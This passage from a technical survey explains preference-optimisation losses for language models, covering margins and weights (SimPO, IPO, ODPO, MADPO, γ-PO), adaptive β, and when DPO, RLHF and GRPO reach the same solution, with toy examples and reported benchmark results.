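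### Fixed margins

SLiC-HF gives every pair the same margin, usually 1, and applies it to the raw log-probabilities. In the toy case, D starts half as likely as C and a quarter as likely as A, so the loss has to raise D's log-probability by 1.69 relative to C and 2.39 relative to A. The difference between those two numbers comes entirely from the reference model, not from the scores.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also use a fixed margin, written γ, and also drop the reference model:

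L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token. This matches how a model generates text more closely than DPO's log-ratios do. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

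They recommend a β of 2 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen response reaches the margin when its average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the rejected response's. For two responses of 300 tokens, that is a difference of 150 in total log-probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which writes out the gradient, describes a strong push that persists until the lead reaches γ/β. However, the push is still σ(0) = 0.5 at that point, and it falls to 0.05 only when the lead is about 2 per token.

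SimPO's results against DPO don't isolate the effect of the margin, because SimPO also removes the reference model and divides by length. Meng and colleagues compared the two methods on AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length. SimPO scored 21.5 and DPO 15.1 when training started from the base version of Mistral-7B, and 32.1 and 26.8 when it started from the instruction-tuned version. The two methods were level on MT-Bench. Meng and colleagues also report that raising the margin, γ, from zero improved quality up to a point and then reduced it.

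### IPO and unanimous preferences

IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks like another fixed margin but is a fixed target:

L = (log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] − 1/(2β))²

Multiplying the bracket by β shows that the implicit reward gap has a target of ½ for every pair, whatever the scores.

The argument for it starts from what DPO does when all the judgments in a dataset favour D over C. The observed win rate is then 1, which implies an infinite gap under Bradley–Terry, so DPO keeps lowering C's probability towards zero. *SLIME* (2026) says that the implicit reward tends to infinity and the KL constraint loses its effect. A larger β slows this but doesn't prevent it. Judgments can be unanimous even when the preference isn't strong. D's true win rate over C is 73%, so three independent judges would all pick D 39% of the time, and with one judge per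 pair, as is usual, every pair is unanimous.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to how a win rate becomes a reward. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives their general objective as maximising the average of Ψ(probability of beating a comparison response) minus a KL penalty. If Ψ is the log-odds, this becomes the usual RLHF objective under the Bradley–Terry model. But log-odds grow without limit, so win rates of 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9, and a win rate of 1 becomes infinite. IPO uses the win rate itself, which can't exceed 1.

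The ½ follows from that choice. Suppose the comparison response is D or C with equal chance, D always beats C, and a response ties with itself. D's average win rate is then ¾ and C's is ¼, so their rewards differ by ½. β therefore still affects how far training shifts the model toward D, even when the judges are unanimous. IPO training multiplies D's probability relative to C's by about 1.65 at β = 1 and by about 148 at β = 0.1.

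Repeated judgments that disagree lower the target, because each win for C contributes −½ and the average is p − ½. The table compares this with the earlier losses when the model learns pairs one at a time from many Bradley–Terry judgments.

| Loss | Final gap, D over C | Final gap, D over A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, with or without a score weight | 1 | 3 |
| Squared loss, target equal to the score gap | 1 | 3 |
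| Fixed margin of 1 for the winner | 1.65 | 3.96 |
| Signed margin equal to the score gap | 2 | 6 |
| IPO | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, describes IPO as amplifying pairs whose true gap is below ½ and damping the rest. This is right when each pair is judged once, because every pair then has the target ½, but with repeated judgments IPO shrinks every gap.

A small uniform target can leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach a loss of zero with the worse response still more likely, if the reference model made it likely enough relative to the better one. This happens in the toy case at β = 1, where A starts out four times as likely as D and is still 2.4 times as likely when the pair meets its target. Only a β below about 0.36 would reverse the order. Like DPO, IPO also controls only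 the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so the loss would not change if both responses became ten times less likely.

In practice, IPO has mostly done worse than DPO. DPO scored higher in nine of the ten settings in which three groups compared them on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, using models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These runs may have been too short for DPO's unbounded gaps to do much harm. If so, they tested the drawbacks of IPO's protection against such gaps but not its benefit.

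### ODPO's offset

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, make the margin depend on the scores. Their loss, ODPO, is DPO with

m = α log(score of y_w − score of y_l)

and α = 1 in the main experiments. The idea is that a response with a much higher score should have to lead by more. The logarithm changes what actually happens, because it is negative for any difference below 1. At the start of training the push is σ(log d) = d/(1 + d), where d is the score difference. It is 0.75 for D over A, 0.50 for D over C, and 0.09 for a pair that differs by 0.1. Compared with DPO, then, ODPO adds a moderate amount to clear pairs and almost switches off near-ties.

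The first experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier gave each review a score between 0 and 2, with negative reviews below 0.5 and positive ones above 1.5. Two reviews with the same sentiment therefore always had a negative offset, and the largest possible offset was only 0.69. Amini and colleagues trained with 14 values of β, drew two sets of samples from each model, and plotted the share of positive reviews against the KL divergence from the starting model. They picked out the points that no other point beat on both measures. With 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, all of these points came from ODPO, and with 7,500 pairs two thirds did.

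In the second experiment, GPT-Neo-2.7B was trained to give less toxic continuations of toxic prompts. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs the methods were close, and 57% of the best points came from ODPO. If the scores were the toxicity classifier's probabilities, no two scores could differ by more than 1, so the offset was never positive. The gain would then have come entirely from learning less from pairs with nearly equal scores.

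Amini and colleagues varied β for both losses, so a hidden change in KL strength can't explain these results. That makes them better evidence than most in this area, although the models were small and a classifier both set the offsets and graded the results. When they held β at 0.5 and raised α from 0 to 1, reward and KL divergence tended to rise together, much as they do when β falls.

In the third experiment, GPT-J-6B learned from pairs of Reddit summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale. A score difference of at least one point gave an offset of zero or more. GPT-4 compared the two models' summaries of 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, and ODPO won 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57% of the time. With 100 posts the standard error is about 5 points, so only the 62% result stands out. Both methods also used a single value of β. The evidence for ODPO is weakest in this experiment,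 although its human scores make it the closest to how developers would use the method.

### Margins and weights in reward models

The same two devices appear in the training of reward models. For Llama 2, Meta asked annotators how much better the chosen response was, with options from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward model's loss then subtracted a margin that depended on the answer:

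L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this with a score weight, which they call scaled Bradley–Terry:

L = −m log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In both losses, m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Weighting a "much better" pair by 3 has the same effect as putting three copies of it in the file, and it doesn't require the rewards to differ by any particular amount.

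Three to five annotators judged each pair, and their judgments of strength were noisy, with agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments and dropped the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement. They also dropped the samples whose average rounded to zero, which were another 22%. Agreement rose to 0.88, and 7,118 pairs remained. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on these pairs and tested how often it preferred the right response on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons.

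| Loss | Trained from scratch | Started from a model that predicts ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| With weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

From scratch, the margin made no difference and the weight added 1.2 points. In the other setting, the margin added 0.3 points and the weight added 1.0. RewardBench may miss much of a margin's effect, because it checks only which response gets the higher reward, and a margin mostly widens the gaps between rewards without changing their order. The wider gaps would matter when RLHF uses the reward model, since doubling every gap halves the effective β.

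Even the gain from the weight is modest. A result of 92% on about 3,000 comparisons has a standard error of roughly half a point, and Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss. A model trained only to predict the helpfulness ratings by least squares, without comparisons, reached 93.0%. So predicting the scores worked slightly better here than using them as weights, and the best results came from doing one after the other.

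The dataset also shows a limit of computing margins from ratings. Annotators had rated each response separately on a five-point scale, and 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a consistent winner. A margin or weight equal to the rating gap would be zero for all of these pairs.

### Should clear pairs or close pairs count more?

Wang and colleagues' weights favour clear pairs. A developer can also drop pairs from the training file, which amounts to giving them a weight of 0, but the evidence on selecting pairs this way suggests not favouring the clearest ones. In experiments by He and colleagues, plain DPO did worse when trained on pairs with the widest score gaps, which a large margin or weight would emphasise, than on pairs with moderate gaps. When they sorted prompts by how much the scores of five responses varied, the prompts with the least variation produced the best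 models, by 4.6 points on Arena-Hard and 3.7 on AlpacaEval 2.

The size of that effect depends on the rest of the pipeline. When He and colleagues improved a DPO pipeline one step at a time, selecting pairs with moderate score gaps raised the benchmark average from 42.15 to 42.60. Selecting pairs with higher absolute scores then raised it to 43.96, a gain three times as large. Pairs with very wide gaps may do badly because one response is so poor that the model learns little by avoiding it, not because the preference is clear.

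Two more recent methods adjust each pair automatically, in opposite directions. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that close pairs are probably noise. Its method, γ-PO, gives each pair its own margin γᵢ, chosen to reduce the loss on that pair, with a penalty that keeps the margins from drifting too far from uniform. It measures the gap in a pair by the model's implicit rewards, not by the scores. Lowering the margin reduces the loss most where the gap is small, so γ-PO takes margin away from close pairs and gives it to clear ones. This shifts training toward pairs the model already gets right. Suppose the usual margin is 1, and γ-PO lowers it to 0.5 for a pair with a gap of 0 and raises it to 1.5 for a pair with a gap of 3. The push on the close pair falls from 0.73 to 0.62, and the push on the clear pair rises from 0.12 to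 0.18.

With SimPO as the base method, γ-PO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama-3-8B from 54.3 to 55.4, Mistral-7B from 29.3 to 31.2, Gemma-2-9B from 70.9 to 72.0 and Qwen2.5-7B from 33.3 to 39.0. The standard errors reported for the uncorrected win rates are about 1.4 points, so only Qwen's gain is clearly larger than chance. The gains on Arena-Hard were bigger. For example, Llama's score rose from 31.5 to 37.3.

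Sun and colleagues also reversed some of the training labels to test whether γ-PO resists noise. It still beat SimPO, by 1.4 points on average with 10% of the labels reversed and by 1.6 with 20%, but its advantage was larger on the original Mistral data, at 2.1 points. If the advantage came mainly from resisting noise, it should have grown as the noise increased.

MADPO, Rho's method, has "margin" in its name but is a weight on the DPO loss, and it favours close pairs. Rho first trains a reward model and uses it to compute the gap h between the chosen and the rejected response. A coefficient c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones, and the weight is

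w = σ(c h)/σ(h)

Unlike the weights above, this one depends on which response won, so it moves the minimum. In repeated Bradley–Terry judgments, the better response wins with probability σ(h), and multiplying by the weight turns that into σ(c h). The average loss is then smallest at g = c h. For D over C with c = 2, the weight is 1.20 when D wins and 0.44 when C wins, and the minimum is at a gap of 2 instead of 1.

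For clear pairs, the weight can become dangerously large. If a label contradicts the reward model by 10 and c is 0.5, the weight is about 147. Rho therefore sets the weight to 1 whenever a label contradicts the reward model by more than a threshold. In a test with 30% of the labels reversed, this cap kept the gradients stable, while without it they grew by orders of magnitude. But the cap also removes most of the damping that the method is meant to provide for clear pairs. For D over A, with c = 0.5 and a threshold of 2, the gap would settle at 1.5 without the cap. With the cap, A's rare wins get a weight of 1, and the gap settles at 2.85, just below the true gap of 3.

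Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, and a language model judged the results on 1,000 held-out posts. MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 points against DPO and by 2 to 11 points against β-DPO, which changes β from batch to batch. Amplifying close pairs accounted for nearly all of this advantage. A version with only amplification beat the untrained model by 80 to 83 points, compared with 48 to 52 for a version with only damping and 42 to 45 for DPO.

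At least two other things could explain the gain. First, amplification makes the target gaps larger, as a smaller β would, and Rho tried only three values of β, from 0.01 to 0.1. Second, MADPO may work largely by ignoring labels that disagree with the reward model. With one label per pair, a label that agrees with the reward model always gets a weight between 0.5 and 2, while one that disagrees by 1 gets a weight of 0.07 if c is 4. MADPO would then be a method for cleaning data, which would fit γ-PO's assumption about noise better than MADPO's own.

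### Weights for responses from other models

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) multiplies the DPO loss by a weight that rises with the current model's probability of generating the two responses, regardless of their scores. Giving likelier pairs more weight is meant to make offline data behave like on-policy data.

The exact correction would divide the pair's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that wrote it. WPO leaves out the division. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that WPO's weights are correct only if the data came from a model that writes every response with equal probability. In the toy case, a dataset with one copy of each response meets that condition. If the responses are samples from the reference model, the data are already on-policy at the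 start of training, and every pair should have a weight of 1. Weights proportional to the probabilities would make B over A (0.3 × 0.4) count six times as much as D over C (0.1 × 0.2), so the model would learn least about D, which is both its rarest response and the best one.

### How much of the gain is tuning?

Other methods leave the pairs alone and adjust β during training. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, start from the fact that DPO's factor σ(−g) shrinks as the model learns. Their method holds it near a chosen level by updating β after each batch:

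β_new = β exp(−η (β × average log-ratio gap − z*))

Here z* is the desired implicit reward gap, 0.4 in the main setting, and η sets how fast β adjusts. If β is 0.01 and the average log-ratio gap is 40, the implicit reward gap is 0.4 and the factor is 0.40. If the log-ratio gap then grows to 80, DPO's factor falls to 0.31, while LSC-DPO gradually lowers β to 0.005, which restores the factor to 0.40.

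The lower β doesn't make the gradient larger, because the gradient is also multiplied by β. In the example, the product falls from 0.0031 to 0.0020, and Qu and colleagues measured a smaller average gradient under LSC-DPO (73 against 90). The lower β does let the model move further from the reference before the loss flattens. β-DPO instead raises β for batches with larger gaps, and the β-DPO paper also reports an improvement over DPO.

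On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, LSC-DPO raised Llama-3-8B from 19.2 to 22.7 and Qwen3-8B from 17.2 to 22.1, compared with DPO. Schedules that changed β in a way fixed beforehand reached at most 20.3 on the Llama model, so the feedback seems to add something. Qu and colleagues also repeated the Llama runs with different starting values of β:

| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
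| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 19.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 15.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

Raising β from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers DPO's score by 10.5 points, three times LSC-DPO's gain over DPO at its best setting. DPO also did best at the lowest β in the table, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap. β-DPO scores higher than DPO at 0.05 and 0.10 but lower at 0.01, so the choice of β alone can decide which looks better.

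SimPO's lead over DPO varies just as much between experiments. It was 5 to 6 points in Meng and colleagues' Mistral runs and 1 to 7.5 points across the four models in the γ-PO experiments. In Qu and colleagues' runs, it was 0.5 points on Llama and −0.4 on Qwen. Since a margin can act like a smaller β, a comparison that tries only one or two values of β can't separate the benefit of a margin from the benefit of a weaker KL penalty.

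## When do contrastive losses and RLHF have the same solution?

DPO's loss is derived from the formula for RLHF's optimal policy, so in theory the two methods should produce the same model. They do in the toy case, where both give D a probability of 0.43 with enough judgments. But this agreement depends on assumptions about the models and the data, and if one of them fails, the two methods can produce different models.

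### The equivalence theorem

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO return the same policy if two main conditions hold. First, the reward model must be able to express the same reward functions that the language model can express through its implicit rewards, and no others. Second, every optimisation must reach its exact optimum.

They picture both methods as projections, meaning searches for the closest member of a set. DPO projects the judgments straight onto the set of language models, by choosing the one whose implicit rewards make the judgments most likely. RLHF projects twice. It projects the judgments onto the set of reward models, then projects the target policy for the fitted reward onto the set of language models. (Maximising reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π_target), as the formula for J showed.)

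The proof takes the projections in turn. DPO and the reward model minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss over the same judgments. If they can also express the same reward functions, they find the same minimum, so the fitted reward r̂ equals the implicit reward of the DPO solution, up to a constant for each prompt:

r̂(x, y) = β log [π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

RLHF's target policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r̂/β). Substituting r̂ gives

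π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) = π_ref(y|x) × π_DPO(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = π_DPO(y|x)

These values already sum to 1, so the target policy is π_DPO. The language model can represent this policy, because DPO training produced it, so the last projection leaves it unchanged. Swamy and colleagues define a language model's reward as its log-probability, without the reference model, so their version of the theorem also requires that the language model can represent the best of all possible policies.

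The theorem holds even when the data is sparse or inaccurate. Suppose four people compare D with C, four compare C with B, and four compare B with A, and each time three of the four choose the better response. The reward model and DPO's implicit reward both end up with gaps of log 3, or 1.10, where the true gaps are 1. RLHF and DPO therefore overshoot the target policy in the same way, with probabilities of 0.07, 0.16, 0.31 and 0.47.

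Under these conditions a reward model adds nothing, because it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the judgments it learned from, and sampling more responses for it to score doesn't add information. Yet in Swamy and colleagues' own summarisation experiments, training on fresh samples beat DPO on the original judgments, so at least one of the conditions must fail in practice. Even when they all hold, the two methods may pick different solutions if several reward functions fit the judgments equally well, because the theorem guarantees only that both methods have the same set of solutions.

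### Self-play fine-tuning and SFT

A related theorem covers learning from demonstrations. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, treats a response from the SFT file as the winner and one of the model's own responses as the loser. Write y* for the response from the file and y for the model's sample. With a linear loss, SPIN minimises

L = −log [π(y*|x) / π_ref(y*|x)] + log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

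The reference probabilities are constants, so the gradient is −∇log π(y*|x) + ∇log π(y|x). Averaged over the model's own samples, the second part vanishes, because probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

Only the SFT gradient is left. In the toy case with D in the file, the model samples A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. Each update raises D's logit by 1 and lowers the sampled response's logit by 1, so the two changes cancel when the sample is D. On average the logits of A to D change by −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and +0.9, exactly as in one step of SFT on D, so the losing responses only add noise.

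SPIN's expected gradient stays proportional to the SFT gradient throughout training only if the loss is linear and the losing responses are freshly sampled from the current model. SPIN normally uses the logistic loss, which weights each pair by σ(−g), where g is the pair's gap. Every gap starts at 0, so all pairs get the same weight and the first update is proportional to the SFT gradient. After that, the weight varies between losing responses, so their gradients no longer average to zero.

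### From a squared loss to a policy gradient

These theorems compare whole training runs or average updates. The score-matching losses of RPO are more closely linked to REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, because that link holds sample by sample. RLOO samples several responses to a prompt and makes each one more likely if its reward is above the average reward of the others, and less likely if it is below.

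Sun and colleagues use a squared distance built the same way, in which each response's implicit reward and score have the average of the other responses' values subtracted. With two responses, the loss is

L = ½[(s₁ − s₂) − (r₁ − r₂)]² + ½[(s₂ − s₁) − (r₂ − r₁)]² = [(r₁ − s₁) − (r₂ − s₂)]²

where s is the implicit reward and r the score. Since s is β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], the difference R = r − s is the score after the KL penalty, which is the quantity that RLHF trains on. The loss is therefore (R₁ − R₂)². The gradient of s is β∇log π, so the step that reduces the loss is

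−∇L = 2β(R₁ − R₂) [∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)]

RLOO uses the other response's R as the baseline for each response, and averages the two terms:

½(R₁ − R₂) ∇log π(y₁|x) + ½(R₂ − R₁) ∇log π(y₂|x) = ½(R₁ − R₂) [∇log π(y₁|x) − ∇log π(y₂|x)]

The two updates differ only by a factor of 4β, so rescaling the learning rate makes them identical. If the untrained toy model samples D and A, their values of R are 3 and 0, so RLOO raises D's logit by 1.5 and lowers A's by 1.5. Under the target policy at β = 1, R is 1.55 for every response, so the update is zero for every pair of samples, not just on average.

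The average update from the contrastive loss follows the gradient of J, the expected reward minus the KL penalty, only when the responses are sampled from the current model. This holds even if the model can't represent the target policy. On a fixed dataset, the loss still has its minimum at the target policy if the model can represent it, but the updates no longer follow the gradient of J.

If the KL distance replaces the squared distance, (R₁ − R₂) becomes σ(r₁ − r₂) − σ(s₁ − s₂). This term is also zero at the target policy, but it compresses large differences. Sun and colleagues compare the effect to GRPO's reward normalisation.

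### Is GRPO a contrastive method?

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main purpose of the group is to provide contrasts between right and wrong answers. The usual explanation is instead that the group mean estimates how well the model normally does on the prompt, so larger groups give better estimates.

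With rewards of 0 and 1, a group of m correct and n wrong responses has advantages of √(n/m) for the correct ones and −√(m/n) for the wrong ones. If we ignore PPO's limit on each update, the average gradient over the group is

[√(mn)/(m + n)] × [average ∇log π of the correct responses − average ∇log π of the wrong ones]

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula and interprets it as a weighted average over all pairs of a correct response y_w and a wrong response y_l. Each pair contributes ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x), as in DPO, with a positive weight. Suppose C and D count as correct, and the toy model's four responses are A, A, B and D. GRPO then raises D's logit by 0.43 and lowers A's by 0.29 and B's by 0.14. A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong has no effect.

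Sharing this difference is a fairly weak form of equivalence. Every pairwise loss in the earlier sections shares it too, but they reach different solutions because they weight it differently. DPO's weight shrinks as the implicit reward gap grows, while GRPO's depends on how many responses in the group were correct. Wu and colleagues also leave out GRPO's KL term. Without it, training would keep moving the toy model's probability to C and D until A and B had none.

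One useful prediction of the contrastive view is that groups of two should work. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 if one response is correct and the other wrong, and 0 otherwise. If the success rate is p, a correct response is paired with a wrong one with probability 1 − p, so its average advantage is 1 − p, and a wrong response's is −p. Large groups give the same values divided by √(p(1 − p)), so the average advantages differ only in scale, even though a group of two seems to give a very poor estimate of p. For the toy model p is 0.3, so the average advantages are 0.7 and −0.3 in groups of two, and 1.53 and −0.65 in very large groups.

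The extra factor matters more when a model trains on many prompts. It multiplies the update by 2 on a prompt with a 50% success rate and by 10 on one with a 1% success rate, so large groups give very hard and very easy prompts more influence over the shared parameters. Wu and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this helps.

They trained three models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using groups of two and 16 samples, and tested them on five benchmarks. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time. The drop in average accuracy was small but persistent, appearing in 19 of the 25 comparisons, including all 15 for the smaller models. The result does not favour the contrastive explanation over the ordinary one, because a policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline is also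 correct on average with two samples.

The experiments used only right and wrong answers. With graded scores, two-sample GRPO would learn only from which response scored higher, because dividing by the standard deviation turns any difference into +1 and −1. It would push equally hard on D against A and D against C, whereas two-sample RLOO, which keeps the size of the difference, would push three times as hard on the first pair at the start of training.

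*The Secret Engine Behind RLHF* interprets RLHF and DPO as contrastive methods. In this interpretation, both use positive and negative samples derived from the base model to maximise mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

### Testing whether two losses are the same

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a mechanical test that writes a loss as a function of some gap between two responses and checks three conditions. First, the gap must be a difference between two scores, each belonging to one response, so that the gaps for D over C, C over A and A over D add up to zero. Second, any weight on a pair must depend only on the prompt. Third, the function must be strictly monotone, so that a larger gap always means a stronger preference.

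A loss that passes the test has a unique standard form, made up of its scores (shifted to sum to zero), its prompt weight and its function. Two losses are equivalent if their standard forms match. If a loss fails, the test returns a counterexample.

One match is between DPO and self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which its inventors derived from a two-player game. According to Gaikwad, SPPO's gap simplifies to

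β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) − β log π_ref(y_w|x) + β log π_ref(y_l|x)

which is DPO's implicit reward gap with its terms in another order. Of the 33 methods in the analysis, 25 pass, and they reduce to 14 standard forms. Ten of them share DPO's.

GRPO fails because its weights depend on the rest of the group. If a group contains only C and D, their advantages are −1 and +1, a difference of 2. If it contains all four toy responses, C and D have advantages of 0.45 and 1.34, a difference of 0.89. Adding A and B to the data doesn't change DPO's gap between C and D. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' argument because they compare the direction in which a pair pushes, while Gaikwad compares how much weight the pair gets.

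The test has weaknesses. Gaikwad also rejects RLOO for depending on the group, but the other responses don't affect the difference between two RLOO advantages, which is always K/(K − 1) times the difference in their rewards, where K is the group size. The test also counts two losses as equivalent if they merely order the responses in the same way. It therefore puts conservative DPO in the same class as DPO, although with a single judgment and an assumed label accuracy of 90%, conservative DPO's implicit reward gap stops growing at 2.2, while DPO's grows without limit. Gaikwad acknowledges that equivalent losses can have different gradients and lead to different parameters, so the test is good for recognizing a new derivation of an old loss but not for predicting where training will end.

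### When the language model can't represent the target

Because a real language model shares its parameters across responses, it may be unable to represent the target policy. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what this does to DPO. With unlimited judgments that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL(people's choice probabilities for y and y′ ‖ the model's)

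where the sum runs over all pairs and n(y, y′) is the number of times people judged each pair. If the model can fit every pair, all the terms are zero and the counts don't matter. If it can't, the pairs with the most judgments determine the compromise.

Given accurate rewards, RLHF instead finds the policy with the highest J that the model can represent. The starting model is one of the candidates and has a KL penalty of zero, so RLHF, unlike DPO, is guaranteed not to end up with a lower expected reward than it started with.

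In Gopalan and colleagues' example, a model starts with equal probabilities for three responses with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. It has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities for the best, middle and worst responses are proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. Suppose nearly all the judgments compare the middle response with the worst. People prefer the middle one 73% of the time, and DPO can match that rate only by raising θ, which makes the middle response more likely but the best one less likely. The table gives the result at β = 1 for different sets of judgments.

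| Training | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all judgments on middle against worst | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers for each pair | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all on best against middle | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| DPO, nearly all on best against worst | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2.75 |
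| RLHF with accurate rewards | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

DPO overshoots in the fifth row. Its reward is higher than RLHF's, but so is its KL penalty, and its J is lower as a result (2.09 against 2.15). None of these failures comes from noise or poor optimisation. Gopalan and colleagues also mention an earlier example, with a symmetric reward, in which DPO doesn't change the model at all.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, changes DPO's gap by adding an adjustable number for each response. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the model can't express, which would otherwise distort the policy. A penalty restricts them to adjustments that wouldn't change RLHF's solution when β is large. In the example, the best and middle responses must receive the same adjustment. Their gap then settles at its true value of 1 regardless of the judgment counts, as in the fourth row. For large β this is also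 RLHF's solution, though at β = 1 RLHF goes further.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The comparison didn't include RLHF, so it doesn't establish that AuxDPO did better because it moved closer to RLHF's solution.

RLHF therefore has the advantage when the language model is too limited, provided the reward model is accurate. The advantage reverses if the reward model is the limited one. Suppose the toy reward model had to give C and D the same reward, while the language model could represent any policy. DPO would still reach the target policy, but RLHF would leave C twice as likely as D, as in the reference model, because their rewards are equal.

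If the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, the equivalence theorem can apply again, in which case RLHF and the contrastive loss return the same imperfect policy. Collecting new judgments on the current model's own responses can then do better than either method, because more of the judgments are about pairs relevant to what the model now writes.

### When the data miss likely responses

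Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study what happens when the preference data leave out responses that the trained model might produce. They assume that the responses come from the reference model. Global coverage then means that no policy the model could learn makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference model does:

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every π, x and y

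They prove that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if this condition holds. In the toy case it holds with C = 10, since D's reference probability is 0.1. For 300-token responses in which each token has a probability of 0.5, C would have to be about 10⁹⁰ if the model could learn to put all its probability on one response. RLHF needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because its KL penalty keeps the trained policy within that range.

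RLHF and DPO apply the KL penalty to different responses. RLHF computes it on the model's own samples, so it penalizes a strange response as soon as the model starts to write it. DPO's loss contains only the responses in the dataset. For example, we could add a fifth response, E, to the toy prompt, with a reference probability of one in a million and no judgments. Halving the probabilities of A to D and giving the other half to E leaves every gap in the DPO loss unchanged. Under RLHF with β = 1, E would need a reward of about 15 to get half the probability, five times the reward of D. Song and colleagues show that DPO's KL divergence from the reference model can even be infinite, although DPO was derived from an objective with a KL penalty.

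This is compatible with the equivalence theorem, which holds whatever the data cover, because the two results make different assumptions about rewards. The theorem assumes that the reward model is as flexible as the language model, so a reward model that fits the judgments could also give E a reward of 15. Song and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded, so their result applies if reward models in practice give moderate scores to unfamiliar responses, which is plausible but not certain.

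Missing coverage thus favours RLHF, with two qualifications. First, a small KL divergence doesn't by itself keep every ratio small. Song and colleagues calculate that a policy with a divergence of ε can give a response probability p even if its starting probability was lower by a factor of up to about e^(ε/p). That factor is about 220 for p = 0.1 and ε = 0.54, the divergence of the toy target policy. Second, DPO can fail even with good coverage if the language model is too limited. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, every response starts with a probability of one third, so C is 3, and DPO still lowers the reward.

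Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples. Nobody has to judge these samples, so HyPO still doesn't need a reward model. In tests on summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated HyPO above DPO, and HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model.

### When judgments are scarce

How much each method has to learn from the judgments matters when there are few of them. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) compares the errors of the two methods for linear rewards and log-linear policies. It assumes exact optimisation, which separates the error caused by limited data from the error caused by imperfect training.

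Swamy and colleagues argue that a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it. For example, a reward can recognise a good route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy must choose the right direction at every junction to produce one.

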